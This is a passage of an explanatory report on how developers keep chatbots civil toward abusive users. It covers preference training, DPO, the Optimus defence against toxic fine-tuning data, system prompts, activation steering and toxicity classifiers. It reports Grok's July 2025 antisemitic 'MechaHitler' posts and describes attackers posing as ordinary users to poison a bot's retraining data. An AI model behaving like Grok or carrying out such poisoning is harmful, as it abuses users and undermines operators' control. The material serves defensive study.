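In the second stage, the model compares pairs of replies and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. Those choices train a reward model, as human choices would. According to Rafailov and colleagues, people contribute to the labels in this approach only by writing a rubric.

The main advantage for tone is that a company can produce as many hostile conversations as it likes and label them all by the same standard. If it changes its mind about boundary setting, it can revise the principle and relabel everything in a day or two. The weakness is that the labelling model may share the faults of the model in training. If it doesn't detect the sarcasm in "a charming comparison", neither its critique nor its ranking will catch it. Misreading a rule does more harm in training than in a test, because it teaches the model to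 follow the wrong rule instead of only producing a wrong score.

Written principles can also serve as training text. Anthropic reports on its alignment research blog that training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour was often insufficient. It had more success teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, and training on fuller descriptions of Claude's character. Training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also improved results, even on tests that did not resemble the stories. These experiments concerned ethical conduct rather than manners. If the results carry over to tone, a model that has learned why it shouldn't humiliate people might stay civil in kinds of quarrel that its training examples never covered.

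### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then optimising against it is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. They started from the formula for the best p and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every reply to a given conversation, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The reward gap between two replies then depends only on how far the model has moved each of them from its starting probability. Putting this gap into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b:

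loss = −log σ( β log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β log(p(b)/p₀(b)) ).

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each training step raises the probability of a relative to b, and the step is larger when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. The developer needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to generate new replies during training.

In the illustrative example, training raised polite replies in the calm conversation from 98% to 99.72% and cut rude ones from 2% to 0.28%, so the difference between the two logarithms is 2. In the hostile conversation, polite replies rose from 60% to 91.7% and rude ones fell from 40% to 8.3%, and the difference is again 2. The DPO loss would therefore be the same for both, even though the hostile conversation still has about thirty times as many rude replies. Developers can't detect this problem from the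 training loss alone, so they have to count rude replies in hostile conversations.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). DPO matched or beat the older method, but the tests didn't include long quarrels. The choice of pairs also seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues applied DPO with a general-purpose set of preferences to the model trained on clean text, the model's toxicity score fell only from 31.15 to 29.67.

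### How later fine-tuning can undo the training

Many businesses take a model that its maker has already trained to be polite and fine-tune it on their own conversations, which can make it rude again. Li and colleagues cite research showing that DPO leaves the parts of the model that produce toxic text in place and only teaches the model to bypass them. They also cite a finding that fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training even when the people doing it mean no harm.

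Cheruvu and colleagues measured how toxic fine-tuning data affects a model and built a defence called Optimus. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat on 40,000 examples of everyday conversation, 30% of which they had replaced with offensive exchanges. When they gave the model toxic messages, 50.8% of its replies were toxic, compared with 8.8% for a model fine-tuned only on clean conversations. Almost no replies to harmless messages were toxic, so a company that tested its bot only on such messages would have missed the problem.

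They ran a second version with 10% subtler toxic examples, in which the assistant agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a prejudiced opinion or failed to notice that a user was in distress. In this version, the rate of toxic replies rose from 13.1% to 59.6%.

Optimus first uses a classifier to find toxic examples in the new data. Cheruvu and colleagues built one such classifier by asking a safety-trained model whether it would be safe to continue each conversation and treating a "no" as a sign of toxicity. Optimus then replaces the reply in each flagged example with a harmless one, called healing data, which is either a fixed apology or an empathetic reply that a model writes to suit the conversation. After fine-tuning on the repaired data, Optimus applies DPO, with the new reply as preferred and the original toxic reply as rejected.

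| Treatment of the training data (LLaMA-2-Chat) | Toxic replies, offensive data | Toxic replies, subtler data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations only | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic conversations added | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced with tailored ones | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Flagged replies replaced, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Removing the flagged examples isn't enough, because the classifier misses some and the model learns from those. Replacing the replies in the flagged examples works much better, because the model then trains on good answers to toxic messages. As in the illustrative example, deleting hostile conversations removes training the model needs to handle them.

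The defence is meant to work with an imperfect classifier, and it does to a fair extent. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 37% of the examples in which the assistant ignored a user's distress. When Cheruvu and colleagues used that tool with tailored replies, the full method still cut the rate to 9.7% on the subtler data, but left it at 15.4% on the offensive data, above the clean level of 8.8%.

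They also lowered the classifier's recall (the share of toxic examples it finds) to 15% for one kind of toxicity at a time. For prejudiced opinions and ignored distress, the results stayed close to the clean level. For agreement with toxic remarks, the largest group, 46% of replies were still toxic. The paper's claim that Optimus tolerates an 85% loss of recall is therefore true only of the smaller groups. DPO can generalise from the examples it has, but it has too few when the classifier misses most of the largest group.

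Two other features of the experiment may make the results look better than they are. The classifier that counted toxic replies in the final test found only about 60% of them, so the true rates are probably higher throughout the table. Also, any non-toxic reply counts as a success, whether or not it helps. The fixed apologetic sentence had even lower rates (0.2% and 3%), but it wouldn't give a customer with a missing parcel a delivery date, which Tern's policy treats as a fault.

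Fine-tuning took about two and a half hours with the DPO step and one and a quarter without it, not counting the time to write the new replies. This modest extra time seems worthwhile for a company that retrains its bot on recent chats, because abusive users then write part of the training data. In a simulation of this with a much smaller model, attackers who posed as ordinary users got the bot to give toxic replies to 55% of toxic messages. A layered filter reduced this to 18%, and Optimus reduced it to under 1%.

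### What the laboratories disclose

The large developers say much less about how they train tone. The most informative account describes a mistake in training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI rewarded the model for writing in that style, and the reward happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

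The habit then spread to replies in other styles. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, a model that never had the Nerdy personality. Replies from one round of training had become examples for the next. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

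Goblins are harmless, but sarcasm rewarded in a "cheeky" personality could spread in the same way and might turn up in a bank's chatbot. The spread could also be useful, because courtesy learned in calm conversations may carry over to hostile ones, and a developer might then need fewer hostile examples than the arithmetic above suggests. The developer would have to measure how far it carries over.

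Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document "plays a crucial role" in training, and concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. Anthropic promises to report such gaps in the system cards it publishes with new models. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives results from long conversations about biological weapons, surveillance and influence operations. Those results concern what the model will help with, so they can't show how it speaks to someone who insults it.

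Google publishes a tone score in its model cards, but it covers only how the model sounds when it declines a request. The score rose by 7.9% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a further gain of 0.02%, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports a gain of 8.9% over Gemini 3 Flash. The cards don't give the starting levels, so readers can't tell how good the tone was before or is now.

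None of the three cards explains how Google trained the models' tone or how they respond to abuse. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", but doesn't specify whether the training included hostile users. This is a significant gap because the card names possible degradation in multi-turn conversations as one of the model's two main risks.

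## Adjusting tone with instructions and internal steering

Most companies that run a chatbot rent the model and have no say in how its maker trained it. They can still adjust its tone without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The easiest way is to write better instructions. A company that runs a model on its own machines can also use steering, which means altering the model's internal calculations while it writes a reply.

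### Writing instructions for rude customers

Tern Parcels might start with a short, friendly system prompt that works well until a customer turns nasty. The table shows such a prompt and a better one, each with a compliant reply to a customer who wrote, "You're useless. A brick could do your job."

| | System prompt | Reply that complies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "You are Tern's friendly delivery assistant. Be polite and match the customer's tone." | "Ouch! Bricks are terrible at tracking parcels, though. Yours should arrive tomorrow before noon." |
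| After | "Answer questions about Tern deliveries in short, plain sentences. Some customers will swear or insult you. Give them the same help as anyone else. Don't copy their tone, joke about their message or comment on their manners. If Tern made a mistake, apologise once and then give the delivery time." | "The date I gave you earlier was wrong, and I'm sorry. Your parcel should arrive tomorrow before noon." |

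The two instructions in the first prompt conflict only when the customer is unpleasant, and the prompt doesn't specify which one takes priority. In the second prompt, Tern describes that situation and specifies what the model should do. Tern can run its insult tests on both versions in an afternoon.

Personality settings let users adjust the tone, such as ChatGPT's base styles and its controls for warmth and emoji. The simplest way to build a setting is to have the app add a prewritten paragraph to the system prompt. Not every setting works this way, since OpenAI trained the "Nerdy" personality with its own reward. A fixed menu lets the company test each option against insults before release. For example, four styles and three levels of warmth would require testing 12 combinations.

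*DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, tested prompts that told models to follow a style at a numerical level from 0 (ignore it) to 2 (follow it strongly). These prompts didn't give fine control over the strength of the style, so a warmth slider built from such instructions may have fewer distinct settings than it appears to.

### Why instructions weaken in long conversations

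When choosing each token, the model gives every earlier token an attention weight. These weights add up to 1, so the system prompt tends to get a smaller share as the conversation grows. If Tern's prompt had 300 tokens and each exchange added 150, the prompt would make up half the text after two exchanges but only about 5% after forty. Its share of attention would differ from these figures because attention isn't spread evenly.

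*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The system prompt was an instruction to answer only in French, and a user wrote in English for eight turns. The model replied only in French in 78% of the conversations. When the researchers increased the attention paid to the system prompt, the figure was between 84% and 91%, but with only 32 conversations in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. In a separate test with long single replies, the extra attention made the model start writing about the instruction itself much more often.

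Larger and newer models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 28-message conversations. The same four models also rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54.

| What Leins and colleagues added during the conversation | Average rating near the start | Average rating at the end |
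|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The full persona description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| A correction written for the particular lapse, up to five times | 26.6 | 18.9 |

For the corrections, a separate model compared recent behaviour with behaviour at the start and wrote two to four sentences on what had got worse. For Tern, a correction might read "Your last two replies commented on the customer's language. Leave that out." The researchers also tried sending the fixed texts only when the ratings had moved too far, but this worked no better overall than sending them every eight messages. A company that only wants to repeat its prompt can therefore do so at fixed intervals.

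These figures probably exaggerate the risk to civility. The role of a distractible student is very different from a model's usual manner, and Leins and colleagues cite work in which models that stopped following instructions returned to their default style, which is polite for most assistants. A bot that drifts from Tern's prompt is therefore more likely to start scolding customers for their language than to insult them. However, a hostile conversation pushes a model toward rudeness, and neither experiment included one.

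### Grok in July 2025

A badly chosen instruction can do more harm than a forgotten one. Late on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these replies were unprompted.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed three of them. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

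According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to make its replies engaging. They also led it to reinforce views that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. xAI said the line about tone in particular made Grok follow the earlier posts when it should have responded responsibly or refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

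xAI's explanation is plausible, since models readily continue hostile text with more hostility, but it accounts less well for the unprovoked replies. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI gives no figures from its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

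The line about tone looks harmless on its own, and Tern's first prompt contains a very similar one. A change to a system prompt affects every conversation at once, so it needs the same adversarial tests as a new model.

### How activation steering works

As a model processes a token, it represents it as a list of numbers, often several thousand, and updates the list in each of its layers. These numbers are the model's activations. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and many traits of a reply seem to correspond to directions in that space. To find and use the direction for toxicity, a developer would take these steps:

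1. Have the model answer the same questions in a toxic and a civil manner, using opposite system prompts, and discard any answers that miss the intended tone.
2. Record the activations at one layer while the model writes, and average them separately for the toxic and the civil answers.
3. Subtract the civil average from the toxic average. The result, v, is a vector that points from civil to toxic.
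4. When the model writes a new reply, change the activations h at that layer, for every token, to

h' = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength. A positive α should make the reply more toxic and a negative one more civil.

Suppose that a model had only two activations. Two toxic answers give (4, 0) and (6, 2), with an average of (5, 1). Two civil answers give (0, 3) and (2, 5), with an average of (1, 4). The vector v is therefore (4, −3). While the model is answering an abusive user, its activations are (4, 2), close to the toxic average. With α = −0.5, they become

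(4, 2) − 0.5 × (4, −3) = (2, 3.5),

which is close to the civil average. With α = −3, they would become (−8, 11), far from anything the model produces normally, and the reply might make no sense. Steering also moves activations that were fine already. With α = −0.5, the civil average itself would move to (−1, 5.5).

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *Persona Vectors*, so that a developer only has to describe a trait in words. The method uses five pairs of opposite system prompts and 20 questions to produce 200 answers, according to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues studied traits such as evil, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and focused on suppressing them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that subtracting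 a persona vector could also correct unwanted changes from later fine-tuning.

### How well steering controls rudeness

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on rudeness in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which includes "impolite" among its four traits. They extracted vectors from the open model OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during pre-training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still steer the finished assistant. Fine-tuning on example replies weakened the effect of the impolite vector but not of the other three, probably because the examples were polite. Post-training therefore made rudeness harder to bring out but didn't remove the direction for it. The experiment added rudeness to replies to neutral questions, so it doesn't show how well subtracting the vector would restrain a model when users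 are abusive.

Other researchers have steered models away from toxicity, usually while the models continue passages of text. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) used 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Its method cut toxicity by up to 43% relative to an earlier steering method, without harming general language ability. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) also tested steering for politeness, which it says earlier papers had barely explored.

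People can notice the effect of steering on tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people give more than 7,000 ratings of texts steered towards six emotions. A moderate strength of about 0.15, on a range from 0 to 0.35, reliably strengthened the intended emotion and kept the text easy to understand. The effect was large for disgust and fear but very small for surprise, so steering that works for one tone may not work for another.

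*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, but still had to tune their strength for each task. A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs, according to earlier research cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). A company that subtracts a rudeness vector might therefore make an occasional reply ruder.

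### What steering does to the rest of the reply

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits such as agreeableness, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, perhaps because the model needs facts about the person as well as a manner.

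Steering had severe side effects on coherence and relevance. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance to the question, roughly half the score with prompting. Some of this loss came from steering too hard, because both scores fell steadily as the steering strength rose.

The usual tests can miss this damage. Izawa and colleagues found that for almost all traits, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% even when steering was strong enough to make the model's writing incoherent. They reduced the incoherence by steering only three attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier tokens. When they made Qwen2.5-7B more humorous while keeping coherence at 80 or above, the average humour score was 60.7 with this method and 17.8 with ordinary steering.

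Another remedy is to steer only when necessary. *GAPS* (2026) refines methods that decide when and where to apply a steering vector. On Gemma-3 4B, one of its two models, selective steering preserved much more general knowledge than constant steering at the same toxicity rate.

Older methods reweighted the next-token probabilities instead of changing the activations. One of them runs the model with and without an instruction and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The second run takes extra computation, which reduced output per second to 41% to 86% of normal in *DIAL*'s measurements. *DIAL* trains a small add-on to imitate this method through steering, which kept the speed at 96% to 99% of normal.

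*DIAL* also shows that simple steering can perform much worse than a good prompt. On a test of expressing 500 concepts, scored overall from 0 to 2, steering by subtracting averages scored 0.32, prompting 1.05 and the trained add-on 1.06. Combining the add-on with a prompt scored 1.20, so steering may be most useful as a supplement to instructions.

### Holding a model to its assistant character

A developer can also try to keep the model in its usual role rather than suppress rudeness specifically. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the average across all characters from the activations of the model's normal assistant character. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a reply is to that character. It should be somewhat related to politeness,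 since in Llama 3.3 70B the traits least like the normal assistant included "petty", "sarcastic" and "flippant", while the most similar included "patient" and "diplomatic".

Lu and colleagues then followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant character, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, and practical questions tended to bring it back. This is weak evidence that a coding assistant would stay close to the character when a user is abusive, since "Fix it" is still a practical request, but the study didn't test abusive users.

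Their remedy, activation capping, moves the activations only when they fall below a floor:

h' = h − u × min(h·u − τ, 0).

Here u is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the assistant character, h·u measures how far the activations h lie in that direction, and τ is the floor. In the two-number example, the direction from toxic to civil is u = (−0.8, 0.6). With τ = 0.5, the hostile case (4, 2) has h·u = −2, which is 2.5 below the floor, so capping moves it to (2, 3.5), the same point that steering reached. The civil average (1, 4) has h·u = 1.6, which is above the floor, so capping does not change it.

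Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Bas and Novak found a much worse trade-off for ordinary steering. However, Lu and colleagues measured harmful content rather than rudeness, and neither model was among the most capable available.

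A cap set in English may not work in other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.91 for Spanish but 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state lay below the floor that suited English. An English cap would therefore alter even normal replies in those languages, most of all in those with little text online.

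### Choosing between prompts, settings and steering

| | System prompt | Personality setting | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes to write, plus testing | Every option needs testing | Needs access to the model's activations, example replies and careful tuning, but can add little running cost |
| Reliability over many turns | Weakens, though repeating it helps | Likely to weaken in the same way if the app adds it as text | Acts on every token, so a long conversation doesn't dilute it, but evidence from hostile conversations is lacking |
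| Main side effects | Instructions can combine badly, as in Grok's case | A style that suits calm users may grate on angry ones | Can make replies incoherent or irrelevant, especially at high strengths |

A company should normally start with the system prompt, because it can correct a mistake there within minutes. Tern rents its model, so it can't steer unless the provider supports it. A company that runs its own model may find steering worth trying if the bot still insults people after the company has improved the prompt and repeated it during long conversations. A light cap is probably safer than constant steering. The company should have people read a sample of the steered replies, because an incoherent answer can pass both a toxicity classifier and a knowledge test.

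## Detecting toxic replies with classifiers

Training, instructions and steering make rude replies rarer but don't rule them out, so many companies also run a toxicity classifier alongside the chatbot. The classifier can block rude replies if it checks them before the user sees them, but otherwise it can only record them.

### How a classifier is made and what its score means

To make a classifier, a developer collects texts, asks people to rate them, and trains a model to predict the ratings. The model turns each text into a list of numbers h and computes the score

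s = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the logistic function and training sets the values of w and b. Training reduces

loss = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s),

where y is 1 if the raters called the text toxic and 0 if they didn't. For a text they called toxic, a score of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.60 and a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, so training pushes the score up.

A classifier learns the standard its raters applied, which may differ from the one its maker published. Perspective defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the rating instructions let people call a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions, so a curt remark that would drive nobody away could count as toxic.

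Scores from different services also mean different things. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it calibrated its scores to reflect the probability that a text belongs in a category. If the calibration is good, about 80% of texts that score 0.8 for harassment are harassment. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a severity score that moves in steps of 0.2. Hartmann and colleagues say a Perspective score doesn't measure agreement among raters, although people often explain a score of 0.8 as meaning that eight in ten readers would find the text toxic. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, adjusted the scores using a collection of texts, half of which were toxic.

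A classifier's scores need to be adjusted for how common toxicity is in the texts it scores, because very few chatbot replies are toxic. Suppose that in a collection where half the texts are toxic, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only one chatbot reply in 1,000 is toxic, those odds must be multiplied by 1/999, and the same score means a chance of about 0.4%. A company that copies a threshold from another service, or from a study of different texts, may therefore get very different results than it expects.

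### Fixed categories, guard models and written policies

Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint score a text in several fixed categories. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists insult, profanity, threat and identity attack among its attributes. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists 13 categories, including harassment and hate, but none for profanity. Tern Parcels, whose bot must never swear, would need a separate check for swearing if it used OpenAI's endpoint, though a list of swear words would probably be enough.

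Such scorers are quick and cheap to run, but their categories capture little about tone. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 words, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so an insult at the end of a long reply would not have affected the score.

OpenAI reports the accuracy of its omni-moderation model by category in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), using tests from September 2024. The measure is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The model scores 0.832 on harassment and 0.637 on threatening harassment. The score for threats may be lower partly because they are rare in the test data, which tends to lower this measure.

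*Guard models* are language models trained to judge whether a message is safe, usually with the rest of the conversation as context. Alibaba's Qwen team trained one, Qwen3Guard, on 1.19 million examples, with labels chosen mostly by a vote among other Qwen models (Qwen, 2025). The examples included pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the model from treating the shared words as a sign of danger.

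Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, unsafe and controversial. To create the controversial label, Qwen trained a strict and a lenient model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label wherever the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (lenient mode). The choice has a large effect on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall:

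F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Test set of English user messages | F1 of Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | F1 of Qwen3Guard-8B, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Qwen reports an average of 90.0 by taking the better mode for each test set. With either mode fixed, the average is slightly below the 87.0 of an earlier guard model, PolyGuard. The choice of modes is still useful to an operator that knows how strict it wants to be. On replies, the mode matters less, and Qwen3Guard's average of 83.9 beats the previous best of 79.9.

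Qwen3Guard puts insults in a category called "unethical acts", together with discrimination, extremism and some misinformation. Most of its other categories concern dangerous or illegal content, so a high F1 score is little evidence that the model detects rudeness in an ordinary reply, such as one about a parcel.

In principle, a model that applies the operator's own written policy is better suited to judging tone than an ordinary classifier, which never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces two such models from OpenAI, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They receive the policy along with the text, reason about how it applies, and then give a verdict. In the software that Mozilla describes in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system prompt and the answer ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

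Tern could write, "A reply violates this policy if it mocks the customer, even politely." That rule covers "What a charming comparison", which fits none of OpenAI's fixed categories well. If Tern later allowed gentle jokes, it could edit the rule without collecting new examples or retraining.

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave the models several policies at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. The unmodified version of the larger model managed 32.5%, so the special training helped. This is a strict test because a single wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

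On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 79.3. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version scored 82.8 in lenient mode, although the two companies may have set up the test differently. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy therefore makes most sense when a company has an unusual standard or few examples. Neither company reports separate results for sarcastic replies, so Tern would have to run its own tests of its rule about mockery.

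| | Fixed-category scorer | Guard model | Policy-following model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Result | A score in each category | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | A verdict, with reasoning |
| How an operator changes the standard | New thresholds | Strict or lenient mode | A new policy text |
| Main drawback for tone | Categories may not match the tone policy | Concentrates on dangerous content | Slow and expensive to run on every reply |

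### Why most alarms can be false

Whichever classifier a company chooses, it has to decide when a reply counts as toxic. A lower threshold raises *recall*, the share of truly toxic replies that the classifier flags, but it also flags more harmless ones. *Precision*, the share of flagged replies that are truly toxic, depends heavily on how common toxic replies are. If t is the share of replies that are toxic, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless replies that the classifier flags), then

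precision = r × t / (r × t + f × (1 − t)).

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are toxic. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 950 of the toxic replies and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is under 9%, because 950 of the 10,940 flagged replies are toxic, even though it classifies about 99% of all replies correctly.

| Illustrative set-up | Toxic replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
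|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% false-alarm rate | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 1% false-alarm rate, then a slower model checks the flagged replies | 855 | about 500 | about 63% |

The results in the middle row require a better classifier, since raising the threshold on the same one would normally lower recall too. In the last row, the slower model reads only about 1% of all replies, and of those it keeps 90% of the toxic ones and 5% of the harmless ones. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for risks such as self-harm, where a slower reasoning model reviews what small, fast classifiers flag. This reasoning still took up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

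The same classifier is much more precise in hostile conversations. In the earlier illustration of reward training, about 8% of replies to abusive users were still rude. At that rate, 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate give a precision of 89%. A company could therefore act more readily on a flag when the user has been abusive, provided the false-alarm rate isn't higher in those conversations.

Real classifiers have often done worse than these illustrations. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of open-domain chatbots, compared Perspective with the majority vote of three of its authors and found a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people rated more comments benign than toxic in every band of Perspective scores except the highest, where the two were about equal. Both studies are old, and people disagree about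 what is toxic, but the results show why a company should test a threshold on its own replies. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only about one toxic reply at the illustrative rate, so the company also needs replies from hostile conversations.

### Where to check and what to do with a flag

OpenAI's service can score the user's message and the reply in a single request. A flag on the user's message can alert staff to a threat, but it's a poor reason to refuse help. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* includes a sample rule that makes the bot stop and say it can't engage in abusive behaviour if OpenAI's service flags the user's message for harassment. With that rule, Tern's bot would turn away the customer who called it useless, which would violate Tern's policy.

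The reply matters most for tone, but the classifier should also receive the user's message, or it will miss replies that merely agree with an insult.

Many chatbots display a reply while they are still writing it, so users may see an insult before the check finishes. OpenAI's service returns its scores only once the full reply is available. Tern's replies are two sentences long, so it could hold each one until the check is done, but the wait would be more annoying with a long reply.

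Qwen built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that judges each new token and raises a flag when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. To train it, Qwen had to find where each bad example turned bad. It cut the text off after each token, had several models continue from there, and looked for the earliest point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Another model also had to judge the text up to that point unsafe, without guessing what came next.

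The streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the ordinary version. In 86% of 813 test replies, its first flag fell in the same sentence that human annotators had marked. Streaming also saves computation. An ordinary guard model that rechecked a 320-token reply from the beginning after every 32 tokens would process 1,760 tokens, while the streaming version would process 320. Streaming is probably less useful against sarcasm, which may become clear only at the end of a sentence.

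When a classifier flags a reply, the company can block it, rewrite it, generate a new one or only log the event. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex* describes a cautious arrangement in which the service scores each generated reply, passes a flag to the developer's application and stores the scores for later review. Logging alone doesn't prevent users from seeing a rude reply, but it lets a company measure false alarms before it starts acting on flags.

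The right response to a flagged reply depends on the classifier's precision. If Tern blocked every flagged reply in the million-reply example, it would withhold 9,990 harmless answers to stop 950 toxic ones. If it instead generated a new reply each time, most of the affected customers would only wait a little longer. Rewriting the flagged reply could also work, but a model that removes the sarcasm might change the delivery time stated in the reply, so the new text needs its own check.

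Regeneration can be very effective against insults that the classifier detects. Suppose that 8% of drafts are rude, drafts are independent, and the bot regenerates until one passes. If the classifier catches 95% of rude drafts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 0.4% of the replies that users receive would be rude. But if all the rude drafts were sarcastic and the classifier caught only a fifth of them, 6.6% of replies would be rude.

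Qwen tested a related method on prompts that try to draw out harmful content. When the streaming guard flagged a reply, the software went back up to 40 tokens and tried to steer the model towards a safer continuation, retrying at most five times. One model judge's safety rating for Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. The experiment didn't test rudeness, but it suggests that a service can correct a reply without a long delay.

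### Sarcasm, quotations, dialects and other languages

Classifiers tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, so a company can't treat their errors as random. Many of these mistakes happen because a classifier relies too much on particular words. Most of the evidence comes from research on hate speech, so applying it to a chatbot's tone takes some inference.

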